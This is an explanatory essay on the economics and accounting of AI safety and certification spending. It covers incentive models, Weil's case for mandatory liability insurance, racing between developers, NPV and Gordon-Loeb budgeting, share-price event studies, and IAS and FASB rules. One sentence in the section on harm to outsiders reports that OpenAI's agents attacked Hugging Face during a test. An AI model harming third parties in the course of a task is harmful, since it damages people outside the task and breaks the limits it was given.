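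Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which is below its current level. In the researchers' worked case, the product's safety then falls to 0.49, the developer's share of revenue rises from half to about 88%, and the specialist no longer makes any profit.

In a simple example, the two always split revenue equally and the minimum safety level is 0.40. Without a minimum, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives, so a developer that did nothing would have a much less safe product and lower revenue. With the minimum, if the developer does nothing, the specialist has to supply the whole 0.40. The developer therefore stops investing, and its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.20. The specialist's profit falls from 0.1875 to 0.04, and the product is a fifth less safe than without regulation.

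Tsoy finds no such effect, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. A more specific reason is that Tsoy's clients already make up for anything the provider leaves undone, so a weak standard gives the provider no new way to shift work onto them. Which model fits better depends on whether real specialists make up for these gaps voluntarily. A bank's vendor with anxious customers might, but a vendor whose customers never check probably wouldn't.

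Laufer and colleagues also find that safety standards for both companies can help everyone. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1.0, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The two companies might like to agree on these levels themselves, but once the developer had done its part, the specialist could earn more, about 0.31, by stopping at 0.75. Regulation solves this by forcing both to meet the levels, which may help explain why some companies ask to be regulated. A private contract might also work if it included an outside audit and a large enough penalty.

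### Safety requirements and new competitors

A company's safety work can also help its rivals by reducing the company's own performance. *Safety versus performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2025) models an established AI company and a newcomer. The established company has to meet a stricter safety requirement, because regulators watch large developers more closely and the public is more likely to notice their failures. Safety and performance partly conflict in this model, so the established company has to give up some performance, and the newcomer can then match it with less data.

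This advantage can be large. Even if the established company had unlimited data, the newcomer would need only a finite amount. With a value estimated from real language models, doubling the established company's data in a middle range raises the amount the newcomer needs by only about two-thirds. But when the established company has little data, the newcomer needs about the same amount.

An access condition that applied equally to both companies would remove the newcomer's advantage. Jagadeesan and colleagues find that the newcomer needs much more data as the two companies' requirements get closer. Each time the resulting performance gap halves, the data the newcomer needs rises nearly eightfold at first, and later about fifteenfold. A large developer could therefore gain from a trusted market with one strict standard for everyone, even if its customers paid nothing extra for safety.

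The result relies on strong simplifications. The researchers represent AI models with linear regression, a basic statistical method. Users in their model care only about performance once a company has met its safety requirement, and companies don't compete on price. If buyers paid more for safety, the established company would recover some of its costs. In Tsoy's model, additional safety data doesn't make the AI less useful, so how much safety work reduces performance depends on the kind of work a company does.

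### Harm to people outside the sale

The travel agencies pay for some of the accidents their chatbots cause, but much of the harm from the most capable AI could fall on people who have no dealings with the developer or its customers. For instance, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that Hugging Face had no part in.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published in AI Frontiers, University of Houston law professor Weil (2026) argues that customer demand cannot do enough to prevent harm to people other than the customer. Weil contrasts AI agents with the products tested by Underwriters Laboratories, which supporters of private AI certification often cite. Manufacturers pay for the tests, but the lab has good reason to be strict because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it could burn. They want a reliable safety mark, so manufacturers want one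 too. A company that buys an AI agent has much less reason to care whether the agent might attack a stranger's computers.

Suppose a safeguard would cost an AI vendor £100,000 a year and save the buyer £40,000 a year in expected losses. It would also save other companies an expected £200,000 a year, because the yearly chance of an attack that does them £20 million of damage would fall by one percentage point. The total benefit is £240,000 a year, but a self-interested buyer will pay at most £40,000 of that. The vendor would therefore lose money by installing the safeguard, even if an audit proved that it works perfectly.

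Some other AI risks harm the bank itself or its account holders. If the bank's agent grants refunds it shouldn't, the bank loses the money, so it has a strong reason to pay for a better agent. If the agent leaks account details, the account holders suffer most of the harm, but some may sue the bank or move to another one. Demand from customers such as the bank should therefore do more to prevent bad refunds than leaks, and more to prevent leaks than attacks on strangers.

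### Would mandatory insurance help?

Weil proposes that governments require AI developers to carry liability insurance, as nearly every American state does for car owners. Insurers would then assess developers' safety, or hire specialists to do it, and would lose money if they were too lenient. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, but it wouldn't need to judge which models are safe. A new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights would prompt a new assessment. Developers whose systems were hard to evaluate would pay higher premiums, which would give them a reason to let outsiders examine those systems.

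Compulsory insurance could persuade the vendor to install the safeguard when legal liability alone would not. If the vendor in the example were worth £5 million, it could lose no more than that in court. Liability would then add only £50,000 to the value of the safeguard, and the total of £90,000 would still be too little for the vendor to install it. With £20 million of compulsory insurance, the safeguard would reduce expected claims by £200,000. If the insurer lowered the premium by anything close to that, the vendor would gain by installing it.

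That depends on whether the insurer notices and rewards the safeguard, and cyber insurers have a mixed record here. Weil acknowledges that exposing insurers to losses is not enough by itself, and wants them to hold adequate capital and leave customers with part of each loss.

Insurance also can't cover the worst disasters. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than private insurers could pay. An insurer has little reason to charge more for the risk of a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway. Weil suggests public oversight of these risks and a rule that all frontier developers share the cost of a disaster that any one of them causes, as American nuclear operators already do. Courts could also award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe that the developer's practices nearly caused. Weil still expects ordinary insurance to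 reduce some extreme risks, because precautions such as preventing model theft help against both small and large losses.

### Liability, reputation and shared losses

A defender of the market-access argument could reply that developers already have reasons to protect outsiders, including the risk that victims will sue. This works best when the harm is easy to trace, large enough to justify a lawsuit, and small enough for the developer to pay for. Tsoy finds that moving existing liability from clients to the provider changes neither safety nor profits, because the provider passes the cost on through higher fees. This suggests that how much of the harm to outsiders the companies pay for in total matters more to outsiders than which company is liable. Adding new liability can increase safety, but it also reduces the companies' profits and therefore the scale of the business that safety work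 protects.

Reputation may also give developers a reason to prevent harm to outsiders. A bank might leave a developer whose agents attacked a stranger, either on principle or because it feared being attacked next. In the second case, customers see harm to outsiders as evidence of a risk to themselves, so developers can gain or keep business by taking precautions against it. But this incentive covers only faults that also worry customers, and it is probably weakest for small or new developers, whose failures attract less attention.

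A serious AI disaster would hurt the whole industry, which gives every developer some reason to prevent one, but a developer that buys a safeguard gets only part of the benefit. Suppose there are five developers, and a disaster caused by any of them would cost each one £100 million in lost business. A £3 million safeguard lowers the buyer's chance of causing a disaster by one percentage point. On average, it saves the buyer £1 million and the other four developers £4 million in total, so no developer would buy it alone. If a rule made all five buy it, each would spend £3 million and save £5 million on average.

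A 2026 working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, described in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, models a race between firms to build AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. In the model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. As more firms join, each devotes a larger share to speed, and the risk of disaster rises. Firms may keep racing even when they expect the result to do more harm than good, because a disaster would hurt them whether or not they took part.

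Competition can also push Tsoy's clients to spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profits. But a client such as a travel agency avoids its own accidents by making its chatbot safer and can win customers from its rivals, whereas a developer that slows down to prevent a catastrophe shares the benefit with its rivals and may lose the race to them. Evidence that customers reward reliable chatbots is therefore a poor guide to whether the market will reward precautions against catastrophe.

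Shared losses can still restrain developers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can race, slow down or pause, where a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. If neither firm is ahead, both can pause when their AI is moderately more advanced than safety research can handle, but they race when it is far more advanced. Restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted harm to the rest of society, as full liability would require.

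Each firm also needs to know whether the other is holding back. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. Outside verification could help by letting each developer check that its rivals had slowed down too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when one firm can credibly commit to investing more in safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should also slow down, and all of them can be better off. A developer might therefore gain from an audit that none of its customers asked for, provided its competitors believed the result.

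## How to value safety and verification spending

A finance director has to compare the cost of a certificate with its benefit, which may come from new customers, fewer accidents or rivals that slow down too. The director counts only what reaches the company, which leaves out most of the protection for outsiders. The remaining payments and receipts are spread over several years, and the usual way to compare them is net present value (NPV), which converts every future amount into its value today and adds them up. At a discount rate of 10%, $1.10 due in a year is worth $1 now, because the company could invest $1 elsewhere at similar risk and expect to have $1.10 by then.

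For a certificate, the calculation is

NPV = −C₀ + Σ (Mₜ + Aₜ − Cₜ − Dₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

C₀ is the initial cost and r is the discount rate. In year t, Mₜ is the margin on sales gained or kept (revenue minus the cost of serving those customers), Aₜ is the expected losses avoided, and Cₜ is the cost of keeping the certificate. Dₜ is the cost of delay, such as profit lost because engineers prepared for an audit instead of finishing a product.

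Each term is an incremental cash flow, the difference between the vendor's cash flow with the certificate and without it. A contract that the vendor would have won anyway adds nothing to M. If the law already requires the vendor to keep incident logs, those logs add nothing to C. A consultant's report that the vendor bought last year doesn't count either, because that money is already spent whatever the vendor decides.

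### A certificate over three years

Suppose an AI vendor can get a certificate for $2 million now and $0.5 million a year for three years. The vendor can bid on contracts worth $10 million a year in margin, and the certificate raises its chance of winning them from 10% to 25%, which adds an expected $1.5 million a year. Preparing for the audit also makes accidents less likely, which saves an expected $0.1 million a year.

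| $ million | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra margin | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Losses avoided | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cost of the certificate | −2.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Net cash flow | −2.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Worth today at 10% | −2.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

The last row adds up to about $0.74 million, so the certificate is worth buying. But small changes in the assumptions can reverse that answer:

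| Change to the example | NPV, $ million |
|---|---|
| None | 0.74 |
| No losses avoided | 0.49 |
| Discount rate of 20% | 0.32 |
| Extra sales start six months late | 0.05 |
| Certificate is useful for only two years | −0.09 |
| Chance of winning rises to 20%, not 25% | −0.51 |

The discount rate matters less here than the vendor's chance of winning, which must rise by about 12 percentage points for the vendor to break even.

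Few vendors can estimate the rise that precisely. Suppose this vendor's figures come from a trial with an earlier certificate, after which it won 10 of 40 bids, up from 4 of 40. The true rise in its win rate could plausibly be between about zero and 31 percentage points, which would put the NPV between −$3 million and $4.7 million. The vendor would learn more by asking buyers whether they will require the certificate than by refining its discount rate.

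An average can also obscure risk. If the $10 million a year comes from a single contract, the certified vendor still has a 75% chance of losing it and getting almost nothing for the $2 million or more it spent. A large company can make many such investments and expect to profit overall, but a startup might go out of business if its first one fails.

### When every rival certifies

Suppose instead that every serious rival gets the certificate and buyers stop considering vendors without it. Some weaker sellers drop out, so each certified firm now wins 14% of the time. The certificate therefore preserves 14% of $10 million, or $1.4 million a year, in sales the vendor would otherwise lose. With the same costs and avoided losses as before, the NPV is about $0.49 million.

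An uncertified vendor can no longer expect to win 10% of the time, so a manager who compared the 14% with last year's 10% would undervalue the certificate. The extra margin would seem to be only $0.4 million a year, which together with the avoided losses just covers the yearly fee. The certificate would then appear to lose the entire $2 million.

The −$2 million does measure the vendor's loss compared with a market where no buyer requires a certificate. The vendor could therefore reasonably lobby against the requirement and still buy the certificate once the requirement took effect.

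If no sellers dropped out, each certified firm might keep winning 10% of the time. The NPV would then be −$0.51 million, so the vendor should leave this market rather than pay to stay.

### Valuing the safety work separately

A single NPV for safety and certification combined can be positive even when one of the two is a bad investment. Suppose $1.5 million of the initial $2 million in the first example pays for safety work and $0.5 million for the audit, and the safety work accounts for all the avoided losses.

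If the vendor's agent would pass the audit without the safety work, the audit alone has an NPV of $1.99 million. The safety work costs $1.5 million and avoids only $0.1 million a year in losses, worth about $0.25 million today, so adding it lowers the total NPV by $1.25 million, to $0.74 million. A director who values the two separately will buy the audit and skip the safety work.

If the agent would fail without the safety work, the extra sales depend on both, and the vendor should buy both.

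Avoided losses are also hard to demonstrate. *Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, an article reprinted in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015), explains that nobody can observe a security breach that didn't happen. A factory can check the savings from a labour-saving machine against its payroll, but a company that buys security has to compare its actual losses with a prediction of what they would have been without it. The article argues that this makes security harder to sell to senior managers than other cost-saving projects, and harder still than projects that bring in revenue. It also argues that companies tend to spend too little on security until they suffer a major breach.

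Market access could help with this, because a contract that requires a certificate is something a safety team can show the board.

### How much to spend on avoiding losses

The size of the safety budget also needs a rule. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, derived one for computer security that ignores sales and looks only at losses. In their model, v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security. L is the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the probability that someone attacks at all, so the expected loss is vL. If the company spends z, the probability that an attack succeeds falls to S(z, v). The company chooses z to maximise

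[v − S(z, v)] · L − z

It should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

Suppose an attack on a vendor's agent is certain this year, has a 20% chance of succeeding, and would cost the vendor $2 million if it did. The expected loss is $400,000. Suppose also that spending z dollars lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v) = v / (1 + z/100,000). The first $100,000 then halves the expected loss to $200,000, while a second $100,000 would save only about $67,000 more. The best budget is exactly $100,000, or 25% of the original expected loss.

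Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the risk, but by less than the dollar before. They studied two families of formulas for S:

- v / (αz + 1)^β, where α is positive and β is at least 1;
- v^(αz + 1), where α is positive.

In both families, the best budget is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The example uses the first family with β equal to 1, which lowers the limit to 25%.

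This result, widely known as a "37% rule", doesn't hold for every kind of risk. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved that it holds if S never rises with spending z and is log-convex, meaning that each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before.

The proof is short. Let R be the expected loss that remains at the best budget, z*. At that point, one more dollar removes one dollar of expected loss, which is a share 1/R of what is left. Every earlier dollar removed at least as large a share, so the original expected loss, vL, must have been at least R · e^(z*/R). If u stands for z*/R, it follows that

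z* ≤ vL · u · e^(−u)

The largest value that u · e^(−u) can take is 1/e, when u is 1, so z* can't exceed vL/e.

Log-convexity is plausible when a red team finds many independent faults and the company starts with the repairs that offer the best value. It fails when most of the risk reduction comes at the end of the work. If a thief could copy a model's weights through any of six security gaps, closing the first five might barely reduce the risk, and closing the sixth would remove the rest.

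In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed cases in which enough money can remove a threat almost completely. Under Gordon and Loeb's own assumptions, the best security budget in these cases can approach 50% of the expected loss. It can approach 100% if the function relating spending to the probability of a breach doesn't have to be quite as smooth as they assumed.

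The rule can also fail when there are fixed costs. Audits have large ones because a partial audit earns no certificate. Gordon and Loeb assume that the company already has basic security and can add to it in small steps. If the vendor in the example first had to pay $50,000 for a testing system, its best total budget would be $150,000, or 37.5% of the expected loss. The spending would still be worthwhile because it would save $200,000.

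The best budget also depends on how attackers respond. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) models an attacker who can try repeatedly and chooses how many attempts to make. The defender's best budget is then generally well above Gordon and Loeb's figure. A strong enough defence can make the attacker give up by making every attempt unprofitable. If each attempt to trick the bank's agent costs $1 and a success is worth $10,000, attacks become unprofitable once fewer than one in 10,000 succeeds. Cutting the success rate from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000 would make each attempt less profitable but wouldn't end the attacks.

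Gordon and Loeb also show that protecting the most vulnerable system is not always worthwhile. In their second family of formulas, protecting a highly vulnerable system is very expensive. With one set of values, a company should spend nothing if an attack has less than about a 10% chance of succeeding, because the system is already fairly safe, or more than about a 70% chance, because the money would achieve too little. If nearly every attempt to trick a vendor's agent succeeds, the vendor might therefore find it cheaper to withdraw the agent, or remove its access to accounts, than to improve its defences gradually.

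The model excludes catastrophic losses and assumes the company is risk-neutral, meaning the company cares only about average results. The model therefore gives little guidance on the worst risks from frontier AI. It also leaves out harm to others. According to Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, counting that harm would raise the best budget for society by at most 37% of the expected losses to others.

The 37% limit also leaves out sales, so it doesn't apply to a certificate. The certificate in the three-year example costs about $3.2 million in today's money and avoids losses worth only $0.25 million, but it is still a good investment because of the contracts it secures.

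### Waiting to see whether a rule passes

An NPV calculation usually compares investing now with never investing, but a company can often wait. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) shows that the usual rule of investing whenever NPV is positive can fail when the company can postpone the decision and can't recover its money later.

In Pindyck's example, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At a 10% discount rate, building the factory now has an NPV of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an NPV of $386. The company should wait, even though building now would be profitable on average, because waiting lets it avoid building a factory that loses money. If the factory cost less than $642, the income lost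 by waiting would outweigh this benefit, and the company should build now.

Safety and verification spending often has both features. A vendor can't resell an old audit, and it may not know whether a government will require one. Suppose an investment of $2 million in certification is worth $6 million if a proposed rule passes and $1 million if it doesn't, and the chance of passage is 50%. Investing now is worth

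0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 1 − 2 = $1.5 million

Suppose the vendor can instead pay $0.2 million to get ready, for example by organising its test records and reserving time with an auditor. In a year it will know whether the rule has passed, and it will invest only if it has. This is worth

−0.2 + 0.5 × (6 − 2) / 1.1 = about $1.62 million

The vendor gains about $0.12 million by waiting. It saves an average of $0.5 million by avoiding a 50% chance of losing $1 million on a certificate that nobody requires. But it pays $0.2 million for readiness and loses about $0.18 million by receiving the profit from certification a year later.

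That comparison leaves out any sales the vendor loses in the first year because it has no certificate. If those lost sales are worth more than $0.12 million today, it should invest immediately. Pindyck notes that a company may also need to invest before a competitor does. This applies to a vendor that hopes to advertise the first certificate in its field.

The better choice also depends on the odds of passage. At 30%, waiting is worth $0.89 million and investing now is worth $0.5 million, but above about 59%, investing now is better. A government that wants companies to prepare early could therefore achieve a lot by making its plans believable. Pindyck similarly argues that stability and credibility may do more to encourage investment in general than tax incentives or interest rates.

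Postponing safety work is riskier than postponing an audit because the vendor not only loses some sales but also keeps having accidents. The readiness budget should therefore start with repairs that would be worth making even if the rule failed. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues add that companies may invest in security sooner if they share information about threats, because sharing leaves them less to learn by waiting.

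### What share prices show

For listed companies, the share price reaction to a certificate gives an outside estimate of its worth. The price should rise if investors learn that a company has earned a certificate and expect it to bring in more than it costs. Researchers measure this reaction with an event study. They use past data to predict how much the share price would have moved with the market, then subtract that from the actual change to get the abnormal return.

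Malliouris and Simpson (2019), in *The stock market impact of information security investments*, give the example of Capita, a British outsourcing company. Capita's shares rose by 0.787% on the day in 2017 when a subsidiary renewed a security certificate. The expected rise, based on the market's movement that day, was 0.039%, so the abnormal return was 0.748%. Over six days, abnormal returns added up to 4.1%. A subsidiary's routine renewal can hardly have added 4% to Capita's value, so most of the rise probably had other causes. Event studies rely on such unrelated price movements cancelling out over many companies.

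The most encouraging results are from *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* (Deane, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019), which studied 111 announcements by US-listed companies between 2005 and 2015 that they had earned certification to ISO 27001, the information security standard. The researchers first removed 13 announcements that coincided with other important company news. Over the day before the announcement and the day itself, the average abnormal return was 0.72%, and 62% of the returns were positive.

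The smallest third of the companies gained 1.25%, though the evidence for this was fairly weak. The largest third gained 0.40%, which was not statistically significant. Announcements from 2013 onwards, after large data breaches had become front-page news, brought a gain of 1.02%, while earlier ones had no significant effect.

Deane and colleagues multiply the 0.72% by the average company's market value of $36.6 billion to get a gain of $263 million. They also cite an average certification cost of about $100,000, though large companies pay more. A return of more than 2,000 times the cost is implausible. The calculation multiplies two averages, but the largest companies, which account for most of the market value, had the smallest percentage gains. Investors may also have been reacting to what an announcement suggested about the company's management or its plans to win large customers.

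Malliouris and Simpson found the opposite for the same standard. They studied 76 ISO 27001 certificates from an official register, most of them held by companies outside the United States. The average abnormal return was −1.17% over six days around certification. The researchers suggest that investors expected high follow-on costs, or that markets in different countries react differently. The results also likely differ because Deane and colleagues studied certificates that companies had chosen to publicise. A company is more likely to issue a press release about a certificate that will help it win customers than about one that a subsidiary obtained routinely.

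The same researchers also studied 145 awards of Cyber Essentials, the certificate that British suppliers need for some government contracts. Share prices rose by an average of 1.06% over six days. When the researchers limited the influence of extreme cases, the gain fell to 0.30%, and not all statistical tests confirmed it. Cyber Essentials is much less demanding than ISO 27001, so if the difference is real, investors were probably rewarding access to government contracts more than better security. Malliouris and Simpson cite an earlier study consistent with this, in which share prices rose after security investments that companies could exploit commercially and fell after investments meant only to improve security.

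| Certificates studied | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|
| ISO 27001, 111 announcements by US-listed companies | +0.72% over two days |
| ISO 27001, 76 certificates, mostly outside the US | −1.17% over six days |
| Cyber Essentials, 145 awards to British companies | +1.06% over six days, or +0.30% with extreme cases limited |
| ISO 9000, 204 companies | No significant effect overall; +0.63% to +0.85% for small companies |

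The last row comes from *Meta-Standards and Order-Qualifiers* (McGuire, 2005), a thesis on companies that earned the ISO 9000 quality certificate between 1999 and 2002. Companies certified to a stricter version of the standard, introduced in 2000, gained 0.98% to 1.20%, significantly more than those certified to the older version. This fits Spence's theory that a signal is worth more when it is harder for weak applicants to get. However, the stricter version was also new, and investors may have reacted to that. *The impact of ISO registration on New Zealand firms' performance* (Aarts and Vos, 2001) found no share-price reaction to ISO registration.

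Regulation may increase the value investors place on a certificate. University of Liverpool's *Exploring the impact of the Paris Agreement on ISO 14001 certification* (2024) describes research on 3,193 multinational companies certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard. The researchers compared the three years before the 2015 Paris Agreement with the three years after. The certificate added about $315 million more to a company's market value after the agreement than before, and investors valued it more highly in companies operating in countries with strict environmental rules. Much else changed over those six years, so the figure is less reliable than the general pattern.

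### Reading a share-price result

A certificate can be useful even if the return is zero. Its benefits may roughly equal its costs, or investors may have expected it for months and already adjusted the price.

It can also mean that the company is too large for the effect to be visible. The certificate in the three-year example has an NPV of $0.74 million. If it came as a surprise to investors, it should raise the value of a $100 million company by 0.74%, close to the average that Deane and colleagues found. The same certificate should raise the value of a $10 billion company by less than 0.01%, which is too little to distinguish from a morning's ordinary price movements. This may partly explain why small companies show larger gains.

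Longer studies can detect benefits that investors don't recognise at once. *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* followed listed American manufacturers from 1987 to 1997 and compared certified companies with similar uncertified ones. The certified companies' financial performance improved significantly more, although the size and timing of the improvement depended on the comparison group. As with ISO 9001 and sales in California, companies that expected to do well may have been more likely to apply.

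Researchers could use event studies for AI certificates too, but they would need many announcements. If a typical AI company's share price moves by about 3% a day for reasons unrelated to certification, it would take around 140 announcements to distinguish an average two-day gain of 0.72% clearly from chance. Many companies that earn AI certificates are startups without traded shares, and even a very profitable certificate would move the largest developers' share prices too little to detect.

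It might be easier to study how share prices move on the day a government or large buyer announces or postpones a certification requirement. If verification opens markets, shares of companies that already hold the certificate should outperform those of uncertified rivals when the requirement is announced, and underperform them when it is postponed.

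## How safety and verification spending is accounted for

Paying for a certificate can be a good investment and still reduce a vendor's reported profit that year. Economists count spending as an investment if it is expected to bring in money later. Accounting rules are narrower. A company can capitalise a cost, which means recording it as an asset and spreading it over later years, only if the spending leaves it with something that meets the definition of an asset. Otherwise it must expense the cost, which means charging it all to the current year.

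The vendor in the three-year example pays $2 million for a certificate and then gains $1.1 million a year. Suppose it pays on the last day of its financial year:

| $ million | This year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | −2.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Effect on profit if expensed | −2.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Effect on profit if capitalised | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1.3 |

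The accounting choice doesn't affect the certificate's cash flows or net present value unless it changes the vendor's tax bill. But it does change reported profit, which can affect managers' bonuses and loan terms. If the vendor would otherwise earn $3 million this year and its lender requires a profit of at least $1.5 million, expensing the certificate would breach the loan agreement. A manager in that position might postpone a certificate that is worth buying.

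### International rules

Many countries outside the United States, including those in the EU, use rules written by the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). IASB's *International Accounting Standard 38 Intangible Assets* (2004), known as IAS 38, covers software, licences and other assets without physical form. To record one, a company has to pass four tests:

- **Identifiability.** The company could sell or license the item separately, or the item comes from a contract or other legal right.
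- **Control.** The company can obtain the benefits and restrict other people's access to them.
- **Future benefit.** The item will probably bring in revenue or save money. The company must give more weight to outside evidence than to its own.
- **Reliable cost.** The company can measure what it spent on the item.

Much of what safety spending produces fails the control test. A vendor can expect to benefit from teaching its engineers to find security flaws, but their skills usually don't count as an asset because the engineers can leave. Customer loyalty usually doesn't count for the same reason. IAS 38 also excludes the cost of doing business with "a new class of customer" from the cost of any asset. A vendor that spends $300,000 preparing its staff to sell to hospitals therefore has to expense it, even if its only purpose was to enter that market.

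A company may have to expense a cost even if it can recover the money from a customer. In 2020, the committee that interprets the IASB's rules considered a company that trained its staff to serve a particular customer and could charge that customer for the training. The committee concluded that the company had to expense the training costs.

When a company creates something itself, IAS 38 separates research from development. The company must expense all research. It must capitalise development once it can show that:

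1. finishing the product is technically feasible;
2. it intends to finish the product and use or sell it;
3. it is able to use or sell it;
4. the product will probably bring economic benefits, for example because a market for it exists;
5. it has the money and other resources to finish;
6. it can measure the cost reliably.

If a company can't distinguish a project's research phase from its development phase, it must treat all the spending as research. It also can't capitalise costs it has already expensed. In an IASB example, a company spends 1,000 on a new production process in one year, 900 of it before the process meets the conditions for capitalisation on 1 December. Only the remaining 100 becomes an asset, even though the earlier spending was also necessary.

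A developer looking for a way to stop its models from deceiving users is doing research. Once it applies a working method to a model it will soon release, it is probably doing development. A lot of safety work falls between the two, because developers often find out whether a method works by trying it on the model they plan to sell.

### Safety equipment

Physical assets have their own standard, the IASB's *International Accounting Standard 16 Property, Plant and Equipment* (IAS 16), which covers safety equipment directly. Under paragraph 11, safety equipment can be an asset even if it earns nothing itself, because the company may need it to benefit from its other assets. In the standard's example, a chemical manufacturer can capitalise new handling processes installed to meet environmental requirements because it couldn't make and sell its chemicals without them.

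An AI developer could apply the same reasoning to tamper-resistant servers that a government customer requires. The developer must still check that it hasn't recorded its assets at more than it can recover from them. If $1 million of security equipment protects a data centre recorded at $4 million, and the developer can recover only $4.5 million from the two together, it has to write off $0.5 million.

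IAS 16 allows companies to capitalise some inspections. An airline required to inspect an aircraft regularly for faults adds the cost of each major inspection to the aircraft's value, replacing the cost of the previous one. This is the closest the international rules come to treating a safety audit as an asset. But it applies only to physical property, and IAS 38 has no equivalent for software. Under IAS 38, companies can only rarely add later spending to the value of an existing intangible asset.

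### The REACH discussion

The closest precedent for a certificate that gives access to a market comes from the chemical industry. Under the EU's REACH regulation, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical substance per year generally has to register it before selling it in the EU. Registration can require laboratory tests, a safety report and a fee. In 2008, the IASB's interpretations committee, then called IFRIC, considered a request for guidance on how to account for these costs.

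A registration is a weaker right than a patent. The company can't sell it separately, and competitors can register the same substance. Even so, IASB's *Compliance Costs for REACH* (2009), a paper by the board's staff, concluded that it could pass the tests in IAS 38:

- It is identifiable because it is a legal right.
- The company controls it because the authority can't withdraw it arbitrarily and competitors have no free access to the test data.
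- It brings benefits because the company can't sell the substance in the EU without it. Later registrants also have to reimburse part of the testing costs.

The staff compared registration to the chemical manufacturer's safety equipment in IAS 16. They also considered two other compliance costs. Drug trials, like REACH tests, concern a single product, but drug companies tend to expense them until regulators approve the drug, because so few drugs succeed. Companies also expense the cost of complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law that requires public companies to test their financial controls. That work concerns the whole business, and companies must repeat it every year.

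The paper gave the staff's view and was not a ruling. Most companies were expensing their REACH costs, partly because the amounts had been small so far, according to a survey of committee members in a second staff paper, IASB's *Compliance costs for REACH* (2009). In July 2009, the committee declined to take up the question on the grounds that anything it added to IAS 38 would be advice on implementation, not interpretation, according to IAS Plus' *IAS 38 — Compliance costs for REACH*. Companies therefore still have to judge each case themselves.

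On the staff's reasoning, a biometrics vendor that needs a notified body's certificate to sell in the EU has a fairly good case for capitalising the cost, because the certificate is a legal condition of selling a particular product. But the vendor would have to spread the cost over a much shorter period than for a REACH registration, which lasts indefinitely, because it needs a new assessment whenever it substantially modifies its system.

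An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is more like Sarbanes-Oxley compliance, because it concerns how an organisation manages its AI, requires yearly checks and gives no legal right to sell anything. Like a drug company, a vendor that isn't confident of passing an assessment can't capitalise what it spends before success becomes probable. If it spends $300,000 before that point and $50,000 afterwards, it can capitalise $50,000 at most.

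### American rules

Rules from the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) generally require American companies to expense research and development. FASB's *Targeted Improvements to the Accounting for Internal-Use Software* (2025), also called ASU 2025-06, explains that the treatment of software costs depends partly on how customers receive the software. If customers install it on their own computers, the seller expenses its costs until it has shown that the product is technically feasible, then capitalises eligible costs until release. If customers can only reach it over the internet, the seller usually follows the rules for "internal-use" software, which also cover a company's own payroll system. A developer that licenses a model for banks to download may therefore follow different rules from one that offers a similar model online.

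ASU 2025-06 changes the internal-use rules. A company starts capitalising once its managers have committed money to a project and the company will probably finish the software and use it as intended. It can't start while there is significant uncertainty about development, which exists in either of two situations:

- The software has new or unproven features, and coding and testing haven't yet resolved the uncertainty about them.
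- The company hasn't decided on the main things the software must do, or is still substantially revising them.

A company must stop capitalising costs once it has finished all substantial testing. These rules are compulsory for financial years beginning after 15 December 2027, but companies can adopt them earlier.

For new kinds of software, this leaves very little to capitalise. In one of the FASB's examples, a company approves the budget for novel software in February of the first year, resolves the uncertainty on 1 March of the third year and finishes testing on 1 April. If it spent $1 million a month, it would expense $25 million and capitalise at most $1 million. The board acknowledges that sellers of novel online software may expense most of its cost, and considers this reasonable.

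Some commenters on the draft asked the board to explain how the rules apply to training an AI model. The board declined because the question was outside the project's scope. Both the American and the international rules require companies to expense "training", but the word there refers to teaching staff, so those provisions don't settle how a developer should account for training a model.

A vendor might instead try to capitalise a certificate as a cost of winning contracts. American and international rules on contract costs allow this only for costs that the company expects to recover and would not have incurred without winning the contract, such as most sales commissions. The vendor pays a certification fee whether or not it wins the contract, so the fee doesn't qualify, even if the certificate was more important than the salesperson in winning it.

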